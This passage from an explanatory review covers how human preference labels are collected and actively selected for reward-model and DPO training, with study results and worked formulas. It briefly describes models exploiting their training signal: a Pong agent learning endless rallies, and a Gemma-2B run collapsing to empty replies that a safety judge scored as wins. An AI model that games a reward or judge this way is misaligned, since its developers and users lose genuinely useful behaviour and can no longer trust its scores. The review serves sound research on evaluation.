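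The gains from full training on the real data were more mixed. The model trained on the amounts labellers would pay gave the preferred reply 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the model trained on choices. When the researchers gave more weight to prompts where labellers would pay more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on choices did better on style, by 66.7% to 55.6%, which fits the idea that measuring preference strength moves effort from small improvements to important ones. In a simulation, training on preference strength raised average utility by 50%, but the simulated strengths contained no human error.

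### Can people say how much better an option is?

Asking for amounts brings back some of the problems of rating scales. Nobody in the study actually paid, and labellers may differ in what they consider a large amount. Whitfill and Slocum corrected for these differences by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, but this also removes any real difference in how much the labellers cared.

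Kaufmann and colleagues are more cautious about asking people how strong their preferences are, because answering takes extra effort and people may judge their own preferences poorly. In the MultiPref data, using annotators' statements that a reply was slightly or clearly better raised the reward model's score by only 0.6 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, while using agreement between annotators raised it by 3 points. But measuring agreement requires several people to answer the same question, so it can take much more work than asking one person for a number. The search assessors who could mark a page as "definitely" better also rarely agreed on when to do so.

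Other results indicate that stated preference strength does contain information, at least when most annotators agree on which reply is better. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines HelpSteer3, a data set in which several annotators state how strongly they prefer one reply over another. The researchers set aside one annotator's answer and looked at pairs where all the others agreed on the winner. The stronger the others' preferences, the more likely the remaining annotator was to agree. The test doesn't show that the steps between levels are equal, or that a given level means the same degree of certainty each time.

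A model can use the levels without assuming they are evenly spaced. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns where each level begins and ends. It might learn, for instance, that annotators say "slightly better" when utilities differ by 0.5 to 2, and "much better" above that. On new data, its predictions were within one level of the annotator's answer about 85% of the time, though counting a one-level miss as correct is fairly lenient.

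### When ratings and comparisons of the same replies disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked annotators to rate replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale of 1 to 7 and separately to compare pairs of them, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then checked whether the ratings and the comparisons gave the same result for each pair.

| Result | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 42,000 pairs |
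|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27% | 14% |
| Tie in both formats | 13% | 28% |
| Tie in one format only | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

The two formats disagreed on 59% of pairs for people and 58% for the language model. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format, and people reversed their preference in only 14% of pairs. But when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

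Much of this disagreement is probably ordinary noise. The researchers also measured how often one person's direct comparison matched the majority view of three others, and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% agreement between people's ratings and comparisons. By this rough measure, switching format changed the answers about as much as switching annotators.

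Some differences seem to come from how the question is asked. In one example, annotators who compared two replies preferred a dense one to a dull one, but those who scored the replies separately penalised the dense one for not following the instructions. Disagreements were also more common when two replies were close in quality, where a small shift in what people pay attention to can change the answer.

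The format also affected which training data appeared to work best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, they used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies from Alpaca. People then judged the chosen replies against those of another language model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

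| Reward model's training data | Gain when people compared replies | Gain when people rated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Comparisons look like much better training data when people evaluate the result with comparisons, but not when they use ratings. With only 553 instructions, the 0.7-point gap in the last column could easily be chance. A developer who trains and tests a reward model in the same format may therefore overestimate its advantage.

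The experiment can't show which format gives better human labels, because GPT-3.5-Turbo provided all the training data. It also provided about 46,500 comparisons but only 24,600 ratings, and the comparisons cost four times as much.

### How fatigue and haste could reach the model

A tiring format could make the model less accurate by reducing the number of answers or by making each one less reliable. Evidence for the second effect is limited, because studies of annotation rarely track whether the same people's labels get worse as they tire and whether those labels then make the model less accurate.

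*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a number for the annotator's commitment, where 0 means random answers and 1 means answers that follow the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines how far annotators meet the Bradley–Terry assumption and how to motivate them to do so. Both papers model effort in general, and neither shows how quickly commitment falls during a session.

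Suppose fatigue makes an annotator answer 20% of questions at random, and the system doesn't account for this. If the utilities of two options differ by 2, the better option wins 80% of the time instead of 88%, so the system estimates a difference of 1.4. If they differ by 4, the estimate is only 2.0. Random answers make strong preferences look much weaker, but with enough answers, the estimated order is still correct.

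For close pairs, the system would need about 56% more answers to reach the same precision, even if it knew about the random answers. But if the annotator also took half as long per answer, they would still provide 28% more information per minute than a careful annotator.

Shortcuts do more damage if they favour one kind of option. If tired annotators always pick the longer reply, the model will learn to score longer replies higher, and collecting more of their answers will only make it more confident in that pattern. Such a shortcut is hard to distinguish from a real judgement of quality, as with the lawyers' apparent preference for longer documents.

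The brain-scan study comes closest to direct evidence. The two technicians seem to have hurried when they had to compare every pair, and their rankings agreed slightly less than they did after the sort. However, the sort also changed which pairs they saw. In educational assessment, where judges may compare hundreds of essays, *Scale Separation Reliability* quotes earlier researchers who considered monotony the most obvious practical difficulty. Their remark describes the burden but does not measure its effect on accuracy.

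### When active selection makes a model look more reliable

Choosing pairs carefully can reduce the number of answers needed, but it can also make the resulting scores look more reliable than they are. Researchers in educational assessment found this problem in adaptive comparative judgement, where a program pairs pieces of student work that seem similar in quality and teachers or examiners compare them.

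The usual measure is scale separation reliability:

reliability = (V − E) / V

Here V is the variance of the estimated utilities, and E is the average squared standard error of those estimates. If V is 4 and E is 1, the reliability is 0.75. If adaptive selection exaggerates the differences and doubles the spread of the estimates, V becomes 16. If E stays the same, the reliability rises to 0.94 without any new information about the essays.

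Random answers can produce such a spread. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the program then pairs them with other early winners. An essay that wins again appears to have beaten a strong opponent, so its estimated quality rises further. The program rarely compares the essays it ranks highest with those it ranks lowest, so few answers can show that they are equally good. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated this process with random answers and obtained reliability figures above 0.8.

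Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested adaptive selection on real English essays. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.82 when judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays. A separate study without adaptive selection had a reliability of 0.70, but its scores matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better than the adaptive scores did.

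Adaptive selection affects the estimated utilities as well as the reliability figure. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) explains that it can greatly increase the bias in these estimates, which may change the order of the items, and that existing corrections don't solve this. Because of concerns about inflated reliability, the assessment company Digital Assess made its selection less adaptive, and another company, No More Marking, stopped exploring its own adaptive system. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute and a remedy from the team that runs the original software.

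In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies describe another common measure, split-halves reliability, which is how well scores from two halves of the judges agree. This doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of its errors, but it could still mislead if both halves answered questions that the program chose from the same early results. A system that selects its own questions can avoid this by keeping some randomly chosen pairs out of training and testing how well the model predicts people's answers to them.

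## Active selection of comparisons for training language models

Annotators have to read two whole chatbot replies for each comparison, so developers have a strong reason to request fewer comparisons. Developers can choose which prompts to use, which two replies to show and which annotator to ask. Reported reductions in the number of comparisons range from none to 90%.

### From comparisons to a trained model

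The standard method has three stages, which Liu and colleagues set out in their survey. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example replies. They then train a reward model on comparisons. This is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the utility of a reply, instead of predicting the next word. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This last stage maximises

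average utility − τ × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and τ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model may start giving strange replies that the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It relies on a property of the formula above. If a language model maximises it perfectly, the utility of any reply y is

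u(y) = τ × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes y, and π₀(y) is the same probability for the original model. The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when an annotator compares two replies to the same prompt:

u(A) − u(B) = τ × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula turns the language model itself into a preference model. DPO then adjusts the language model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Suppose τ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of reply A and halved that of reply B. The difference in utility is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A 67% of the time.

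A reward model has to score replies it has never seen, while DPO uses each comparison to push the language model towards the preferred reply and away from the other. The best comparisons for training a reward model may therefore be poor choices for DPO.

### Early results with video clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to train simulated robots and players of Atari games before developers applied it to chatbots. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better behaviour. The researchers asked for comparisons because they had found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently. A comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and each experiment with people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. One robot learned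 to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

To choose the clips, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, predicted the answer to each with all three models, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This rule avoids pairs for which all three models predict a 50% chance, which are uninformative pairs that uncertainty sampling can favour. But three models give only a crude estimate of uncertainty.

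Christiano and colleagues then replaced this rule with random selection, using 700 simulated answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Random selection worked better on some tasks. The simulated annotator always picked the clip with the higher true score, so human error can't explain this result. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation, tested possible reasons for these mixed results. It found that the benefit of active selection depends on two properties that vary strongly with the task and its environment.

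The same tests compared training on choices with training on the true scores. Choices worked much better for the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size between tasks. Neither was consistently better for the games.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. If they all came from the start of training, the reward model learned about early, clumsy behaviour and gave poor guidance later. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Language models have a similar problem because their replies change during training.

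### Choosing replies of very different quality

The strongest case for active selection in DPO comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Their system works through a large set of prompts in batches:

1. Thirty language models from 12 families each write a reply to every prompt.
2. A group of small neural networks predicts the utility of each reply and how uncertain that prediction is.
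3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 replies.
4. A judge decides which is better.
5. The system retrains the networks on all the answers so far and starts the next batch.

The researchers compared nine selection rules. Suppose there are only four replies:

| Reply | Estimated utility | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| D | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 |

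InfoMax picks C and D, because the chance that one beats the other is the most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling tries to find the best reply, so it often compares A with B. The researchers' own rule, DeltaUCB, picks A and D, the pair with the largest plausible gap, because their utilities could differ by as much as 4. Their other rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws random plausible utilities for all the replies and takes the reply with the highest, then draws again and takes the reply with the lowest. It usually compares a strong reply with a weak one, but not always the same two.

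The researchers used the resulting comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four tests, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference.

| Selection rule | Replies judged per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model |
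|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random replies against one of the others | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB, which also looks for the best reply | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
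| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With DPO, the rules for finding uncertain pairs or the best reply did worse than random selection, while the two rules for finding large gaps did far better. With either of these two, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better language model than 60,000 chosen at random. The claim that the system needs as little as one sixth of the data is based on this result.

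The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on a full data set without active selection. Random pairs also did well there. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than large gaps when training a reward model.

The rule with the highest DPO score used no judge. Under this rule, the reply from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters always counts as better than the reply from one with 0.6 billion. Much of the rule's lead came from one test, and it did badly with reward models and with two alternatives to DPO. Still, a developer who only wants to use DPO on common tasks may not need to buy comparisons.

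Fewer comparisons also didn't mean less computing. For 60,000 prompts, step 1 alone produces 1.8 million replies.

### When random pairs do just as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no such advantage in online DPO, where the model being trained writes both replies and training continues on each new batch of comparisons. Their active method first picked the prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable and then, from the replies to those prompts, the pairs with the largest gap in the utility implied by the DPO formula.

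They tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the model before DPO. These are the harmlessness results for two of the judges, averaged over three runs:

| Judge | Model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
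| Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 77% | 73% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 61% | 62% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma-2B | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 86% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 69% | 65% |

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, with each cycle of selecting and training taking 181 seconds instead of 9.

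The clearest benefit of active selection was protection from collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its average accuracy on general tests fell by 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. The averages for random pairs combine runs that collapsed with runs that didn't. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern with the weakest judge, losing 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with active selection. Each setting had only three runs, so one or two failures can account for most of the difference.

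The collapses also show that win rates can be misleading. In one run, the average length of Gemma-2B's replies fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose from 50% to over 70%. The judge was a reward model trained for safety, and an empty reply is harmless. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend checking general ability alongside win rates.

They tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters. Careful selection may help even less with larger models, or larger models may behave differently in training.

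### Comparisons that settle which reply is better

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the case for asking about near ties. Their goal is to predict which reply people prefer in every pair of a fixed collection. For this purpose, the system doesn't need an exact utility for a reply that clearly wins. It needs more answers only where the estimated gap could still be on either side of zero. Their simpler rule scores each pair by

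margin of error − size of the estimated gap

and asks about the pair with the highest score. For example:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, few relevant answers | 3.0 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Near tie, many relevant answers | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Winner still in doubt | 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.80 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would choose the first pair, and uncertainty sampling would choose the second. Neither pair needs another answer, since both winners are already clear. As answers accumulate, the pairs still in doubt are increasingly near ties.

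Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one with a small gap ε. A rule based only on the margin of error keeps selecting all of them until it has settled the hardest, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers. The new rule stops selecting the easy pairs and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

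A second, more elaborate algorithm has a general guarantee. With any chosen probability, such as 95%, it identifies the preferred reply in every pair. The main term in the number of answers it needs is

the smallest possible value, over all ways of dividing up the questions, of the largest ratio (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

where the variance is per answer. The number of answers therefore depends on how close the actual pairs are, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this term is within a factor of 1.2 of the theoretical minimum if no gap exceeds 2, and within a factor of 7 if no gap exceeds 4. The proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that there are no exact ties.

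Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on human choices that Anthropic, an AI company, had collected and published. They kept the language model fixed and trained only the final layer of the reward model. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out choices more accurately when their rule selected the training comparisons than when they were selected at random or by four other active methods. It also tended to pick better replies from sets of eight, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

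Uncertainty sampling, which selects only near ties, worked less well. On the human data, it started slowly and then nearly caught up. In a simulation where the 40 hardest pairs all depended on the same combination of features, it selected mostly those pairs, learned too little about the other 60, and did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

### Why the results differ

Melikidze and colleagues did best by avoiding near ties, while Zhao and Jun did best by concentrating on unresolved pairs, many of which are near ties. Much of this difference probably comes from how they used the answers. Zhao and Jun measured how well a reward model orders pairs, and only close pairs are difficult to order. DPO uses each answer to change what the language model writes, so a wrong answer trains the model toward the worse reply. If two replies differ in utility by 0.2, annotators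 prefer the worse one 45% of the time. Of 100 such answers, 55 push the model toward the better reply and 45 toward the worse one, a net of 10 toward the better. With a gap of 4, the net is 96.

This can't explain why Oh and colleagues found no benefit, because their method also selected for large gaps. But it could choose only from replies by a single model, which are likely to be similar in quality, so there may have been few large gaps to find. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a reply from a strong model with one from a tiny model.

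The baselines also differ. In online DPO, even randomly chosen pairs contain new replies from the current model, so they show its remaining mistakes. Oh and colleagues suspect that this leaves little for active selection to add.

The choice of baseline matters even more for the largest reported saving. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched the results of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000, using a 9-billion-parameter language model. The baseline was an offline method, in which the original model writes all the replies before preference training begins. The new method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which replies to compare.

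It also adds a small positive number to the training signal. This signal is normally the predicted chance that a reply wins, minus one half, so a reply with an even chance has no effect. Without the addition, performance eventually dropped sharply during online training. The tenfold saving therefore comes from fresh replies, stable training and active selection together. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million comparisons would match a billion collected offline, but this thousandfold saving is an extrapolation.

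### Choosing who answers

Annotators differ in how consistently they pick the better reply, and the same person may be reliable on cooking but not on law. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) represents this by multiplying the difference in utility in the Bradley–Terry formula by β, the annotator's consistency on the topic. If p is the resulting probability that the annotator chooses reply A, the information one answer provides about the difference in utility is β² × p × (1 − p).

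| Gap in utility | Information from a consistent annotator (β = 2) | Information from an inconsistent annotator (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.026 |

For the close pair, the consistent annotator provides about 13 times as much information as the inconsistent one. For the clear pair, the inconsistent annotator provides about 20 times as much, because the consistent annotator's choice is almost certain in advance. The best annotator to ask therefore depends on the pair. The researchers' method uses D-optimal design to choose the pair and the annotator together.

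In a simulation with 20 annotators and 1,000 answers, the average error in the estimated weights was 1.25 when the system chose both the pairs and the annotators, 1.48 when it chose only the pairs, 2.16 when it chose only the annotators, and 3.30 when it chose neither.

The gains were smaller on PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies. Liu and colleagues turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, divided the annotators into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, and trained reward models on 5,000 selected comparisons. They then used each reward model to pick the best of two to four replies to each prompt. With joint selection, the picked replies had an average human score of 69.7, compared with 68.7 for random selection and 68.4 for choosing only the pairs. Much of a joint method's success on real data may therefore come from its choice of annotators.

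A new project would first have to estimate how consistent its annotators are, which takes extra comparisons. The method was fairly robust when the researchers deliberately set these estimates too high in a simulation.

A more basic problem is that the model assumes everyone has the same utilities and treats any departure from them as inconsistency. Someone who sincerely prefers short replies in a group that prefers long ones will look unreliable, and the system may stop asking them. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that developers have to decide whether to estimate the average preference, the preferences of particular groups or those of each individual. Developers who select annotators for consistency can make this choice without realizing it.

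### Fewer labels, but how many fewer minutes?

Most of these studies saved labels that no person would have had to provide:

| Study | What the system chose | Source of the answers in the selection test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Pairs of clips | True scores from the simulation or game | Better on some tasks, worse on others |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs of replies from 30 models | A language model | As little as one sixth of the comparisons with DPO |
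| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and pairs of replies from one model | Reward models and GPT-5 models | No consistent saving |
| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs of replies from one model | A reward model trained on human choices | A tenth of the comparisons, combined with online training |
| Zhao and Jun | Pairs from a fixed collection | Recorded human choices | More accurate for the same number of answers |
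| Liu and colleagues | Pairs and annotators | Recorded human scores | More accurate for the same number of answers |

In ActiveUltraFeedback, the language model never compared two replies directly. It scored each reply separately from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the reply with the higher average won. Asghari and colleagues' simulated annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and also judged the final results, so their method wasn't tested against fatigue, carelessness or a change of judge.

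None of the language-model studies in the table measured how long people would have taken to judge the selected comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which didn't use active selection, annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long replies to a deliberately difficult prompt. At that rate, 60,000 comparisons would take about 7,000 hours and 10,000 would take about 1,160. The selected pairs would need to take six times as long as random ones to cancel out the saving. That seems unlikely when reading takes up most of the time, especially for pairs with a large gap, which should be easier to judge.

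By the same figure, the extra 172 seconds per cycle that Oh and colleagues measured for active selection are less than half the time a person needs for one such comparison. That delay is serious when a model provides the answers in moments, but with human annotators it would be worth accepting if it saved even one comparison per cycle. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, however, active selection didn't reliably save any.

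Annotators can also provide more information about each pair they read. In the study of long replies, choosing a winner and marking liked and disliked passages took an average of 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing a winner alone. The researchers turned each disliked passage into an additional training pair, so one reading produced about ten pairs instead of one.

Outside language-model training, some researchers have measured human effort and active selection together. *Beyond Labels* (2026) timed people as they picked or ranked words from sets of different sizes, then used those times to choose questions that provide more information per second. In *PREFAB* (2026), 25 people labelled their own emotions, either throughout a recording or only around the moments when a preference model predicted a change. Labelling only the selected moments significantly reduced mental and physical workload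 without lowering label quality, but it saved time only under some conditions.
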